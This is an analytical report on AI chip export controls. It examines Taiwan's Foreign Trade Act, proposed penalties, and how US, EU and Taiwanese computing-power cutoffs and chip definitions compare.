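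The RTX 4090 has enough performance density for the EU's lower band, but the band does not cover it because Nvidia designed it for gamers. The 2025 entry does cover the newer RTX 5090, because the data-centre condition applies only to chips below 6,000.

These differences matter little for the newest data-centre chips, nearly all of which have a TPP well above 6,000. They matter more for older chips and gaming cards, which a buyer can combine in large numbers. EU exporters must still follow American rules for all the chips in the table that 3A090 covers. But German customs officers who find a crate of RTX 4090s bound for Shenzhen have no entry in the EU list to enforce. They could stop it under the EU's rules for unlisted goods if the authorities had grounds to suspect a military use, which is much harder to establish than a TPP.

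## How far has Taiwan gone towards the US cutoffs?

By early December 2026 Taiwan had promised to control exports of AI chips but had not put a computing-power cutoff into its rules. The Ministry of Economic Affairs can add one by publishing a notice, without a vote in the legislature. It used the same power in February 2026 to control quantum computers and other new technologies.

### Where the control list comes from

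The legal basis for Taiwan's export controls on strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) is Article 13 of the *Foreign Trade Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, official English text, 2019). Exporters need a permit for these goods and must truthfully declare who will use them and for what. The ministry decides which goods count as SHTC and which regions are restricted, and announces both in the government gazette and on its website. The Act itself does not list the goods.

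The legislature has no part in decisions under Article 13. But to ban or control trade with a whole country under Article 5, the ministry needs the cabinet's approval and must ask the legislature to ratify the measure within a month.

Taiwan does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the three other main international export control groups, so it has borrowed its control lists from the EU. It adopted the dual-use list and the common military list in January 2009, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. Since 2004 it has also had a "catch-all" control, which lets officials check the use and user of goods that are not on the lists.

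Taiwan's list does not seem to have gained the EU's TPP cutoff of 6,000 automatically, because the ministry updates the list through its own notices. The ministry published its latest revision as a draft on 17 November 2025, three days after the EU published its first AI chip entry, and the changes took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Update of dual-use goods and technology list and general military goods list*. The Mainstream's *Taipei pushes for stronger safeguards on strategic tech exports* reports 18 new items in the draft.

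The ministry has described the February additions as advanced 3D printing, quantum computing and the process technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest type (聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？* (2026)). The additions do not include AI chips, and they resemble the controls that BIS and several allies adopted in 2024.

In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, announced a plan to add AI chips to Taiwan's export control list, which suggests that the February revision left them out. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told a legislative hearing in November that the list lacks 3A090, the American entry for AI chips. This is weaker evidence, because a list that uses EU numbering would not contain an entry called 3A090 even if it covered the same chips.

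The simplest way for the ministry to draft a cutoff would be to copy the EU's chip entries into its next revision. Taiwan would then control most leading AI chips but would miss the same ones the EU does, such as AMD's MI250. The EU's entries would also be an odd choice because Taiwan has promised to match American rules.

### Why China is a special case

Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, the penalty for exporting a listed item without a permit depends on where it goes. Sending it to a restricted region is a crime under Article 27, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500). The employer can be fined as well as the employee. Sending it anywhere else brings only an administrative penalty under Article 27-2, such as a fine of between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million.

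Taiwan treats China as a restricted region for only 12 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines that polish wafers and machines that strip off photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. The restriction used to cover every listed good, and people who sent any of them to China without a permit faced up to five years in prison. *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (Shih, 2012) reported that in May 2012 the government was preparing to end criminal liability for the other goods. Kung's plan would restore it for AI hardware.

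The 12 types remain because of industrial competition. In June 2026 the head of the International Trade Administration, the part of the ministry that runs export controls, told legislators that the aim had been to protect Taiwanese industry's advantage. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), said that Taiwanese companies used to send chips to China for assembly into products that were then sold in the United States, but Taiwan did not want Chinese companies to learn to make advanced wafers (聯合新聞網's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴*). So the government restricted exports of the machines but not the chips. This made sense when the chips were parts for consumer goods, but it makes less sense for an AI processor, whose main value to a Chinese buyer is the computing power it provides in China.

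Because of this arrangement, smuggling AI servers to China would become a crime only if the servers were added to the SHTC list and the ministry made China a restricted region for them. The table shows how each step would affect a company that sends a server with eight H100s from Taiwan to an ordinary buyer in Shenzhen without a Taiwanese permit. BIS would require a licence in every case.

| State of Taiwanese law | Penalty under the Foreign Trade Act |
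|---|---|
| Law in force in early December 2026 | None, unless the catch-all control applies |
| Ministry adds AI servers to the SHTC list | Fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million |
| Ministry also makes China a restricted region for AI servers | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both |
| Legislature passes the bill heard in November | Up to ten years in prison, and possibly a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million |

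Kung evidently has both of the ministry's steps in mind, since his plan relies on the criminal penalty in the existing Act (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*).

The second step could also help customs officers with goods in transit. Under Article 13, specified SHTC bound for a restricted region need permission to pass through a Taiwanese port or be stored in a bonded warehouse there, and customs may detain them. This power does not apply to a shipment of Nvidia chips going from Japan to Hong Kong through Keelung as long as China is a restricted region only for chipmaking equipment.

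### Goods that go through a third country

Smugglers rarely declare China as the destination on export forms. Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan Is Reportedly Proposing Tougher AI Chip Export Rules* cites a Bloomberg report that investigators in the Keelung case suspected one shipment had travelled through Japan to Hong Kong.

The current Act deals poorly with this. Article 27 punishes people who transport listed goods "to restricted regions" without permission. If the papers name a buyer in Japan and the servers go to Japan first, prosecutors would have to prove that the exporter was really sending them to China. Lying to get the permit breaks Article 17, but the penalty is administrative, with the same maximum fine of NT$3 million. Prosecutors could still charge forgery under the Criminal Code, as they appear to have done in Keelung.

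In July 2026 the legislature's legal bureau argued that Taiwan should apply its controls earlier to stop listed goods from being exported through indirect routes (台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口*). A permit check at the port does little to stop goods from being diverted after they have left.

### Huawei, SMIC and the blacklist

Taiwan took its first big step towards American policy in June 2025, when the ministry added Huawei and SMIC to its blacklist of buyers, the SHTC entity list. Exporters need approval before they deal with anyone on the list. Law.asia, a legal publication, warns that exporters without approval risk the full penalties in the Act, including prison. Under the Act's wording, however, the prison term applies only if the goods go to a restricted region, so an unauthorised sale of chips to Huawei in Shenzhen would apparently bring only an administrative penalty.

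The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules, five years before Taiwan's government required it to ask permission. Taiwan's 2025 listing changed little for TSMC, but it gave Taiwanese officials a rule to apply to smaller suppliers. It would not have stopped Sophgo's orders from TSMC, because Sophgo was not on Taiwan's list at the time.

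The ministry was still relying on the entity list a year later. On 9 June 2026 it responded to press reports about tighter AI chip controls and published an updated list at the same time, according to TechNews.

### What Taiwan promised in the trade agreement

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) of February 2026 turned cooperation on export controls into written commitments. In a statement on 2 November, the ministry summarised them in four parts:

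1. Taiwan will take extra measures to keep advanced semiconductors, the equipment to make them, machine tools and advanced computing items from reaching countries of concern, including North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.
2. It will make its export control rules consistent with American ones, in particular the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for semiconductors and related technology.
3. It will set up effective enforcement, with both administrative and criminal action against export violations and smuggling.
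4. It will control exports for national security as well as to prevent the spread of weapons, and will extend its controls to intangible technology.

The ministry's summary contains no number, so Taiwan could keep the first promise by adopting the US cutoff of 4,800, the EU's 6,000 or a list of named products. The second promise suggests Taiwan will use the US number but does not require it, because rules can be consistent without being identical.

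Taiwan's current law falls short on two of the four countries. It restricts exports to China for only 12 types of goods. Russia is not a restricted region, Lin told the hearing, but Taiwan has a separate list of high-tech goods for Russia and Belarus. A first violation of the Russian controls carries a fine of NT$1 million, according to the sanctions reference site Global Sanctions.

The ART is not yet in force in Taiwan. Under Article 7 of the Foreign Trade Act, an agreement that requires Taiwan to change its laws takes effect only after the legislature approves it, and the government has not yet submitted the text. The ministry could adopt a chip cutoff even if the legislature rejected the ART, because its existing authority under the Foreign Trade Act is enough for it to add chips to the list. The ministry's November statement referred to both the ART and that authority.

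### What matching the FDPR could mean

*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to align local rules with the FDPR. It is unclear what this involves. Taiwan does not need a rule like the FDPR for a chip made in Hsinchu, because the Foreign Trade Act already applies to goods leaving Taiwan, whoever designed them.

On a modest reading, matching the US would require Taiwan to control the same goods and buyers as the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), so a shipment that needs an American licence would usually need a Taiwanese permit too. The ministry could make most of these changes by notice.

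On a more ambitious reading, Taiwan would follow the American method and regulate goods made abroad with Taiwanese technology. A chip from TSMC's plant in Japan could then need Taipei's permission to go to China. The ministry would probably need new legislation for this, because the Act regulates exports, imports and transit and gives little support for controls on goods made abroad. Taiwan would also be claiming the kind of power over Japanese exports that the United States claims over Taiwanese ones. The ministry has explained its plans mainly as a way to stop illegal transshipment, which fits the modest reading better.

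Lin said the Act does not cover software and intangible technology, such as a file of manufacturing instructions sent by email. The ministry controls them by including them in a list that it copies from abroad, and Lin warned that it may be exceeding its authority. If he is right, the February control on gate-all-around process technology has a weak legal basis, and Taiwan needs to amend the Act to keep the fourth promise in the ART. The Act defines goods to include patents, copyrights and other intellectual property rights "attached thereto", which supports the ministry's control of technology exported with a product but gives little support for controlling technology exported on its own.

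According to Law.asia, amendments to Taiwan's National Security Act also protect core national technologies from people acting for foreign countries or hostile forces. The law punishes a kind of espionage rather than requiring permits for ordinary business, as an export control does.

### The negotiation during 2026

Smuggling cases led to public pressure for a chip control. The United States brought charges over Super Micro servers in March, and Taiwan's coast guard uncovered the Keelung case in May. Taiwan's government had to explain why its own law did not prohibit such sales.

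In June, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Taiwan had broadly agreed to mirror the American system and would probably restrict chips above a certain level of processing power. The controls would apply to every customer in China instead of only those on the blacklist. Bloomberg also reported that Taipei had not decided how closely to follow American policy, and that senior officials on both sides would have to review and approve the details.

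Kung's statements over the following months bear out much of this. They also show why the ministry did not act quickly:

- On 17 June he told legislators that the ministry had begun work on changing the law. The customs service belongs to the finance ministry, and the National Science and Technology Council would have to determine which chips to control, so his ministry could not decide alone.
- In July he promised a full review of the restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, but said that an explicit extension of the controls affected industry's interests and needed study by several ministries.
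- On 3 September he described two possible routes, which were to amend the Act or to add goods to the existing controls. His ministry was more or less ready, he said, and would respect the timing of the national security agencies that were coordinating the work (聯合新聞網's *高階晶片及伺服器管制收緊方案* (2026)).
- On 12 October, when he announced the plan to list AI servers and cutting-edge chips, he said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones".

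The last statement is the firmest, though "some" leaves room for differences. In the published interview, Kung named types of product but did not mention a TPP cutoff. The claim that Taiwan will use a computing-power cutoff still depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The claim is reasonable because customs officers need a technical test to tell a "cutting-edge" chip from an ordinary one, and the United States, the EU and the UK already use TPP.

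After BIS issued its November rule, the ministry said it would keep exchanging views with Washington on how to apply controls, but it gave no date for its own controls. The February revision took effect 86 days after the draft, including a 60-day notice period. If the ministry published a draft cutoff in January 2027 and followed the same schedule, the cutoff would take effect by the end of April.

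The delay is therefore more political and administrative than legal. Kung's account suggests that the agencies were still deciding which chips to cover and who would enforce the rule.

### The bill heard on 2 November

Chung and other DPP legislators have proposed a different route, a bill that would add two articles to the Foreign Trade Act. The legislature's economics committee held a public hearing on it on 2 November. 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？* (2026) sets out the bill's terms.

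The new Article 13-2 would prohibit unlicensed exports to China of "specific" integrated circuits, key wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment. It would also cover countries, companies and people that China controls or directs, or that help it evade the rules. The new Article 27-3 would punish violations, with the same penalties for anyone who gets the goods to China indirectly, such as through a third place or by resale.

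| | Current Act, restricted region | Current Act, other regions | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | None | 10 years |
| Fine | Up to NT$3 million | NT$60,000 to NT$3 million | NT$5 million to NT$10 million, in addition to prison |
| Loss of trading rights | One month to one year, or cancelled registration | Same, as an alternative to a fine | Not among the reported terms |
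| Routing through a third country | No specific offence | No specific offence | Same penalty as direct export |

The bill would make penalties stricter but would not set a cutoff. The ministry would still publish the list of "specific" integrated circuits. The bill's largest effect would be to let prosecutors charge a trader for the whole route without first proving that a shipment to Japan was an export to China.

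The higher prison term would also change more than the ministry's plan would. Listing AI servers would give prosecutors a more suitable charge than they had in the Keelung case, but the maximum sentence would still be five years.

Lin objected that the fines would still be too small because they are not tied to the value of the goods. He cited the Super Micro case, in which a buyer using a Southeast Asian company's name ordered about US$2.5 billion of servers. The current maximum fine is less than 0.004 per cent of that. The bill would raise the maximum to NT$10 million (about US$308,000), which is roughly 0.012 per cent of the order and about the price of one or two servers with eight leading Nvidia chips. American civil penalties rise with the value of the transaction. But the bill also provides for confiscating the proceeds of the crime, which could be worth far more than the fine if prosecutors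 can find the money.

### What is law and what is not

The measures that people describe as Taiwan's alignment with US rules are at very different stages.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it need the legislature? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and SMIC on the entity list | In force since June 2025 | No |
| Quantum, 3D printing and gate-all-around controls | In force since 11 February 2026 | No, though Lin doubts the basis for controlling technology |
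| Export-control commitments in the ART | Signed, not yet before the legislature | Yes, where they require changes in the law |
| AI servers and advanced chips on the SHTC list | Promised by the minister, without a date | No |
| Prison for sending them to China | Promised by the minister | No, if the ministry makes China a restricted region for them |
| Rules matching the FDPR | Planned by the ministry | Probably, if they reach goods made abroad |
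| Ten-year sentences and a third-country offence | In a bill that has had a hearing | Yes |
| A computing-power cutoff | Reported from unnamed sources | No |

Taiwan has proposed no rule on renting out computing power, so it has no counterpart to BIS's data-centre control. In its November statement, the ministry acknowledged that companies in restricted countries can get around border controls by leasing computing power online, but none of the measures it described would stop this.

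### Who wants what

The ministry has moved from caution to general support. Before the hearing, its trade administration in effect supported the bill's aim without asking for the bill itself. It said it respected the legislators' right to propose amendments, but stressed that Article 13 already authorised it to announce controlled goods and regions.

The ministry also sees practical obstacles that a new offence would not remove. AI chips are small, valuable and easy to hide. A high-performance chip can go into a consumer product as well as an AI system, and the ministry says people have taken ordinary commercial chips out of products and put them into drones and missiles. Many small and medium-sized exporters have no internal compliance programme to screen customers and shipments, and may not recognise a suspicious order.

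The most impatient critics come from the government's own side. On 26 June Chung and the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group that had already held three press conferences on the subject in 2026, announced that he would propose an amendment. They blamed the four heads of the trade authority since 2016, when the DPP took office, for leaving the gap open (Newtalk's *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026)). Their criticism is fair but incomplete. The Kuomintang (KMT), now the largest opposition party, was in power when Taiwan relaxed the rules in 2012, but DPP governments then kept the exemption for a decade while AI chips became Taiwan's most sensitive goods.

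The DPP lost its majority in the 2024 election, so the bill needs support from the KMT or the smaller Taiwan People's Party to pass. The KMT traditionally favours closer economic ties with China, so its members may find a clause that names China harder to accept than a technical list issued by the ministry. This gives the government a practical reason to start with a notice, whatever it thinks of the bill.

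Lin reached the same conclusion on legal grounds. He supported stronger controls on China and listed the ART among his reasons, but he advised the legislators to improve Article 13 instead of creating a parallel Article 13-2. The ministry could then close the gap on chips at once with a wider notice, and the legislature could concentrate on what only it can change, such as controls on technology and fines that rise with the value of the goods (聯合新聞網's *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體* (2026)). This division of work seems better, partly because a cutoff is easier to revise in a ministry notice than in an Act when chips improve.

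Two researchers at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a policy institute in Taipei, disagreed about how much any control would achieve. Wang Kuo-chen said that China obtains advanced chips through small suppliers, third countries and shell companies. He estimated that China was about a year behind in computing power because its chip technology was five to ten years behind. He therefore wanted the controls continued and the penalties raised in proportion to the offence.

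His colleague Liu Meng-chun called the amendment a declaration of policy, meant to answer American concerns and show that Taiwan was working with its partners. He thought enforcement would fall short because production is spread across the world. He expected the ministry to list only high-end chips, perhaps a quarter of all types, and to control them only for certain uses. That would make the Taiwanese rule narrower than the American entry, which covers data-centre chips above the cutoff regardless of intended use.

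In August, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank proposed that Taiwan review the entities the United States listed before 2022 and close the gaps in its own list, but warned against automatically adopting every American designation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026). This advice concerns blacklists, where each entry is a judgement about one company and may rest on evidence that Taiwan has not seen. It applies less well to a computing-power cutoff, because anyone can check a chip's datasheet against it, although Taiwan would still have to decide whether a cutoff of 4,800 suits its own exports.

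Any new rule would apply to server makers and, as Liu pointed out, to foreign companies operating in Taiwan. A Taiwanese permit would mean more paperwork for Foxconn and its large competitors but would close no legal market to them, because BIS already requires a licence to send the same servers to China. According to the ministry, the American customer applies for the licence. Under Taiwanese law the exporter applies, so manufacturers that now leave licensing to Nvidia or a cloud company would need to know more about the final buyer themselves, and they would be likely to complain about this.

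The larger risk for companies is losing the right to trade. If a company breaks the rules on a restricted region, Article 27-1 requires the trade administration to suspend its imports or exports for between a month and a year, or to cancel its registration. A suspended company can complete transactions agreed before the suspension, once officials have verified them, but cannot take new ones. For a manufacturer that ships billions of dollars of servers a month, even the shortest suspension would cost far more than any fine in the Act or the bill.

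## Why is it hard to write one cutoff for several countries?

In June 2026 Taiwan's government agreed in principle to follow the American approach to AI chips, but officials still had to settle the technical parameters before senior officials on both sides could approve a deal (IntelliNews, *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China*, 2026). These are hard to settle because the United States uses several cutoffs, changes them at short notice, and defines them in words that other countries' officials can interpret differently.

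### Which American number?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses three main figures for total processing performance (TPP), each for a different purpose.

| TPP | What BIS uses it to decide | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 (or 1,600 for dense chips) | Whether a chip is on the control list as 3A090.a | One chip |
| 21,000 | Whether BIS reviews a sale to China case by case or presumes denial | One chip, alongside a limit on memory bandwidth |
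| 12 million | Whether supplying a data centre with Chinese customers needs a licence | All the controlled chips those customers can use |

The 4,800 figure is the most natural one for Taiwan to copy because, like an export-permit list, it determines which chips need permission. A Taiwanese manufacturer might argue for 21,000, the figure below which Washington is willing to consider sales to China, and ask why its own government should punish sales that BIS would license. But a chip between the two figures still needs an American licence, and the applicant has to accept a cap on volume and a laboratory test. If Taiwan set its list cutoff at 21,000, the same chip would need no Taiwanese permit.

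The 12 million figure would work even less well as a limit on shipments through a port. A B300 has a TPP of at least 54,000, so 27 servers with eight B300s each come to about 11.7 million. If Taiwan had required permits only for shipments above 12 million, the sellers in the Keelung case could have sent their 74 servers to China in three lots without a permit.

Taiwan would also have to specify whether its cutoff applies to a chip or to a whole server. The economy minister has promised to control "AI servers" as well as advanced chips. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, below a cutoff of 21,000, but a server with eight of them has 126,656. A rule for "servers with a TPP of 21,000 or more" would cover the H200 server but not the H200 itself. BIS avoids this problem by classifying a server according to the chips inside it.

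Two countries can adopt the same cutoff but apply it to different destinations. The US group of arms-embargoed countries, D:5, has 22 members, according to a TechCrunch count cited by The Vanguard USA. Taiwan's ministry named only four of them when it described its trade-agreement commitments. If Taiwan treated only those four as restricted regions for AI hardware, a company that sent H100 servers without a permit to Venezuela, another D:5 country, would face a fine in Taiwan but not prison.

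### H200 and B300 servers for a Chinese buyer

Suppose a Taiwanese company assembles two batches of servers, one with H200s and one with B300s, and ships both directly to an online retailer in Shenzhen. The retailer isn't on any blacklist, and the company hasn't asked anyone for permission. Suppose also that Taiwan has made China a restricted region for any AI hardware that Taiwan lists.

| Cutoff in Taiwan's list | H200 servers, Taiwanese law | B300 servers, Taiwanese law | Both batches, US law |
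|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 (US list) | Crime, up to five years in prison | Crime, up to five years in prison | Illegal without a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| 6,000 (EU list) | Crime, up to five years in prison | Crime, up to five years in prison | Illegal without a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| 21,000 (US review limit) | No export offence, unless the catch-all control applies | Crime, up to five years in prison | Illegal without a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |

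The choice between 4,800 and 6,000 makes no difference here, because the H200 has more than two and a half times the EU's cutoff. At 21,000, the H200 batch would be legal in Taiwan but still illegal under American law, so smugglers would have a reason to switch to the older chip. They would need a bulkier cargo, about 250 H200 servers to match the TPP of the 74 B300 servers in the Keelung case, but Taiwanese customs officers would have no cutoff to enforce against it.

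BIS's milder review covers only exports from the United States, so the company's realistic legal route is to send the H200s there first and then export them to China under an American licence. If Taiwan had listed the H200, the company would also need a Taiwanese permit for the shipment to the United States, since listed goods need one for any destination, and it would have to declare the final user, a company in Shenzhen. Taiwan's officials would then have to decide whether the American licence was enough for them.

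Taiwan might judge the same sale by a different standard than the United States. Its trade administration grants a permit if it finds no risk that the sale will contribute to weapons proliferation, according to 聯合新聞網's *經部修正出口管制清單 新增先進半導體設備等3類*. Under that test, an officer could approve a sale of B300 servers to an online retailer, but BIS would almost certainly refuse it. Taiwan has promised in the trade agreement to add national security as a purpose of its controls, which might do more to align the two countries' decisions than the choice between cutoffs of 4,800 and 6,000.

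### Keeping up with Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change a rule much faster than its foreign partners can copy it. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 chip took effect the day it was published because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS skip the usual public notice and delay.

| | Text or draft released | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data-centre rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 3 |
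| EU lower band for data-centre chips | 14 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 67 |
| Taiwan's last list revision | 17 November 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 86 |

The table leaves out the time officials spend agreeing on a text. The EU's member states confirmed their commitments five months before the Commission announced the 2026 changes, and Taiwan's ministries have been discussing AI chips since at least June. The EU and Taiwan each normally revise their lists once a year. Taiwan's February 2026 revision added 18 new items and made 127 amendments, mostly to definitions, notes and misprints, according to 聯合新聞網's *經濟部：先進半導體設備等18項高科技產品納出口管制*.

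If BIS lowered its cutoff to 2,000 to catch the H20, the American licence requirement would apply in Taiwan at once through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Taiwan's customs officers would have to wait about three months for a matching rule, though Taiwan could shorten the wait because its administrative procedure law lets agencies skip advance notice in urgent cases.

Taiwanese companies would have more to complain about if BIS raised its cutoff. If BIS moved it to 16,000, the H200 would leave the American list, and until Taiwan revised its own list, a Taiwanese seller could go to prison for a sale that an American competitor could make freely. Something similar is probably happening with industrial lasers, though less is at stake. The National Law Review reports that the EU raised its power cutoffs for many of them on 20 November. Taiwan's list is based on the same international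 regimes as the EU's, but it was last revised too early to include that change.

Changes made by private letter are harder still for allies to follow. Even if Washington had shared its April 2025 letter to Nvidia about the H20, Taiwan could not have enforced it directly, because its ministry has to announce controlled goods publicly. If the ministry had published a draft on 1 May and again taken 86 days, the control would have started on 26 July. By then, Nvidia was already saying that Washington had agreed to grant licences.

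BIS kept the same option in its November 2026 rule. The agency can require a licence by telling a single company that its goods pose an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data centre, according to the National Law Review. Some American requirements will therefore never appear in a published rule that an ally could copy.

Changing controls quickly also makes them hard for exporters to plan around. In 2025, Taiwan curbed chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its representative office, then reversed itself 48 hours later (IntelliNews). At the legislative hearing on 2 November 2026, several lawyers asked for controls that are objective, reasonable and predictable, so that law-abiding companies do not run unnecessary risks (聯合新聞網).

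### Copying American law or referring to it

An ally can copy the American numbers and definitions into its own list, or it can adopt a rule that refers to the American list "as amended". If Taiwan adopted such a rule, any chip that needed an American licence would automatically need a Taiwanese permit.

An ally that copies the US text keeps control of its own rule, but the copy goes out of date and can include the original's mistakes. The EU copied a worked example that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written for a cutoff of 4,800, without fully adjusting it to 6,000. An ally that had copied entry 3A090 from BIS's January 2025 rule would have copied a worse mistake. The first row of the entry's licence table applied to the whole entry "except 3A090.a", which is the paragraph for the most powerful chips. BIS corrected the row 26 days later so that it applied to 3A090.a. The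 corrected text still tells exporters to use the highest value a manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", where "annual" is evidently a slip for "manual".

An ally can also copy the words of a US rule and end up with a different meaning. For example, BIS now says that the phrase "for an entity" has always covered some data centres with mainly Chinese customers, as Holland & Knight explains. A Taiwanese judge reading the phrase in Chinese translation would have no duty to agree.

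Referring to American law would solve all of these problems but create worse ones, mainly that a foreign agency would decide what counts as a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan's Constitutional Court has limited this kind of delegation even to Taiwan's own cabinet. In Interpretation No. 680, in 2010, it struck down part of the anti-smuggling law because the legislature had let the cabinet decide which goods were contraband without setting clear enough limits. A law that gave the same power to an office in Washington would be much harder to defend. Lin Ching-fu, the law professor who testified in November, already doubts that the ministry may control software and technology by adopting foreign lists, even though the ministry publishes those lists itself.

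A reference to the American rules would also import policy choices that have little to do with the chip. When BIS added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November, it exempted buyers with a US headquarters or parent. If Taiwan's law had followed automatically, without any decision by a Taiwanese official, a Taiwanese cloud company would have needed Taipei's permission to send Taiwanese-made servers to its own data centre in Malaysia, while an American rival would not.

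Allies must also decide whether to follow the published American regulations or only the rules that BIS enforces. Mondaq reports that BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and for the next 18 months the two differed. During that time, a Taiwanese company that sent H100s to Poland without a licence would not have faced action from BIS. If a Taiwanese law had referred to the American regulations as amended, the company could still have been committing an offence in Taiwan.

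Taiwan could refer to the American list as of a particular date, which would keep the decision in Taipei, but the reference would go out of date just as a copy would. It would probably be better for the ministry to copy the numbers into a notice and commit to reviewing them whenever BIS changes its own. In the meantime, it could use its catch-all control.

### Definitions that can change the result

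Two countries with the same cutoff still need to measure chips the same way. This is simple for a processor with one large die, such as the H100, but harder for processors that combine several dies.

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of the "logic dies" in its package that are made with a non-planar process. For example, an invented processor might have a TPP of 3,000, one computing die of 400 square millimetres and two dies of 200 each that handle memory traffic, all made with such a process. Counting all three dies gives an area of 800 and a density of 3.75, while counting only the computing die gives a density of 7.5. BIS counts all three, so the chip falls under 3A090.b, and the EU does not control it. If a translator rendered "logic die" as a die that performs calculations, the chip would exceed the 5.92 density cutoff that both the US and the EU use.

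It is also unclear whether to count the bottom die of each stack in HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. That die contains control circuits that manufacturers make with non-planar logic processes, a case the American definition doesn't mention. If regulators counted those dies, a package with six stacks would gain several hundred square millimetres of area and its density would drop.

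A small disagreement about die area can change how a chip near the cutoff is classified. Nvidia's A100 would drop out of the EU's lower band if an authority put its area just over 2 per cent higher. Datasheets usually leave out die area, so officials may rely on the designer's word or on outside estimates.

**"Designed or marketed for data centres".** Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming chip, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8. Suppose a Taiwanese company mounts it on a slim card and advertises the card for AI servers. The EU's test appears to depend only on design, so the chip would stay uncontrolled there. BIS also considers marketing, but the note to 3A090 does not specify whose marketing counts. A Taiwanese rule would have to settle whose does, and officials would then need to check advertisements as well as datasheets.

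**Low-precision arithmetic.** Even the bit length can be disputed. In one of Nvidia's 4-bit formats, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. BIS's wording points to 4, because the numbers being multiplied are 4 bits long. Someone who used 4.5 would calculate 67,500 TPP for the faster B300 instead of about 60,000. The chip is far above every list cutoff either way, but using 4.5 would mean a data centre passed 12 million TPP with 178 chips instead of 201.

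A government might also decide that 4-bit arithmetic exaggerates a chip's value for training and start counting at 8 bits. A data centre would then need 301 B300s to exceed the same cutoff. Governments do differ on this. The UK's first AI chip entry counted bit length in its own way.

TPP does not count memory bandwidth, so a country that copied 3A090's processor tests exactly would still let the H20 through. BIS defines memory bandwidth for whole chips in a supplement on licence applications, where an official in Taipei who copied only the control list would miss the definition. The bandwidth figures that analysts connect with the H20 letters come from a bill in Congress, so they are not a safe basis for another country's criminal law.

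### Proving what is in the box

Once a customs officer knows which chips a server contains, checking them against the cutoff is easy. Most disputes will be about identifying the chips, since a smuggler can relabel a server or describe it as an ordinary one, and AI servers share broad customs categories with other computers. The officer can open the case, but large heat sinks usually cover the processors. Software can report which chips are installed, but only if the server is running, and few inspection sheds have a power supply ready for an eight-chip H100 machine, which can draw about 10 kilowatts.

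The paperwork ultimately relies on the chip designer's figures. A server assembler such as Foxconn uses the figures it receives from Nvidia or AMD. BIS's presumption that an advanced chip is controlled applies only to foundries and packaging companies, not to assemblers. The exporter then declares the goods to customs. This paperwork is good enough when an honest exporter ships a well-known product. It is less reliable for a chip that a cloud company has ordered for its own use, which may have no public datasheet.

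The United States has set up an independent check only for H200s bound for China. The laboratory that checks their TPP, memory and link speed must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale. A Taiwanese laboratory therefore cannot do this test, although BIS trusts several Taiwanese packagers to vouch for transistor counts. BIS would have to accept foreign laboratories before the United States and Taiwan could share results.

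A shared table of products would take less work than shared testing. A few designers account for most of the chips that smugglers want, so officials could list each model with its part numbers, TPP, die area and status under each country's rules. BIS already publishes a table of the countries and items that qualify for its exception for equivalent controls. The cutoff should stay in place, because otherwise a new model would be uncontrolled until someone added it to the table. The table could create a presumption that listed models are above the cutoff, which an exporter would have to disprove. Customs officers could then check a part number without needing to understand how computing power is measured.

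### How much difference is acceptable?

There is a strong case for accepting small differences between countries' cutoffs. A Taiwanese cutoff of 6,000 would cover every B300 server in the Keelung case, and so would 4,800. The chips between the two figures are mostly older products such as the A100 or gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, and American law would still cover them. Taiwan has no cutoff now, so spending a year agreeing on the perfect number would do more harm than setting it at 6,000 instead of 4,800. The ministry also seems willing to proceed in stages. Officials said advanced chips and computing items would come first, and machine tools would reportedly follow in a later round, according to 聯合新聞網.

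Different cutoffs can help smugglers. A buyer who learns that one port checks for a TPP of 4,800 and another for 6,000 will use the second. A determined buyer can make something useful out of chips between those cutoffs, since three RTX 4090s have about the same TPP as one H100. Taiwan's ministry lists differences between allies' controls, and uneven enforcement, among the things that make smuggling harder to stop (聯合新聞網). But gaming cards are a slow way to build a large cluster, and matching the cutoffs would not help much if one port rarely inspected shipments.

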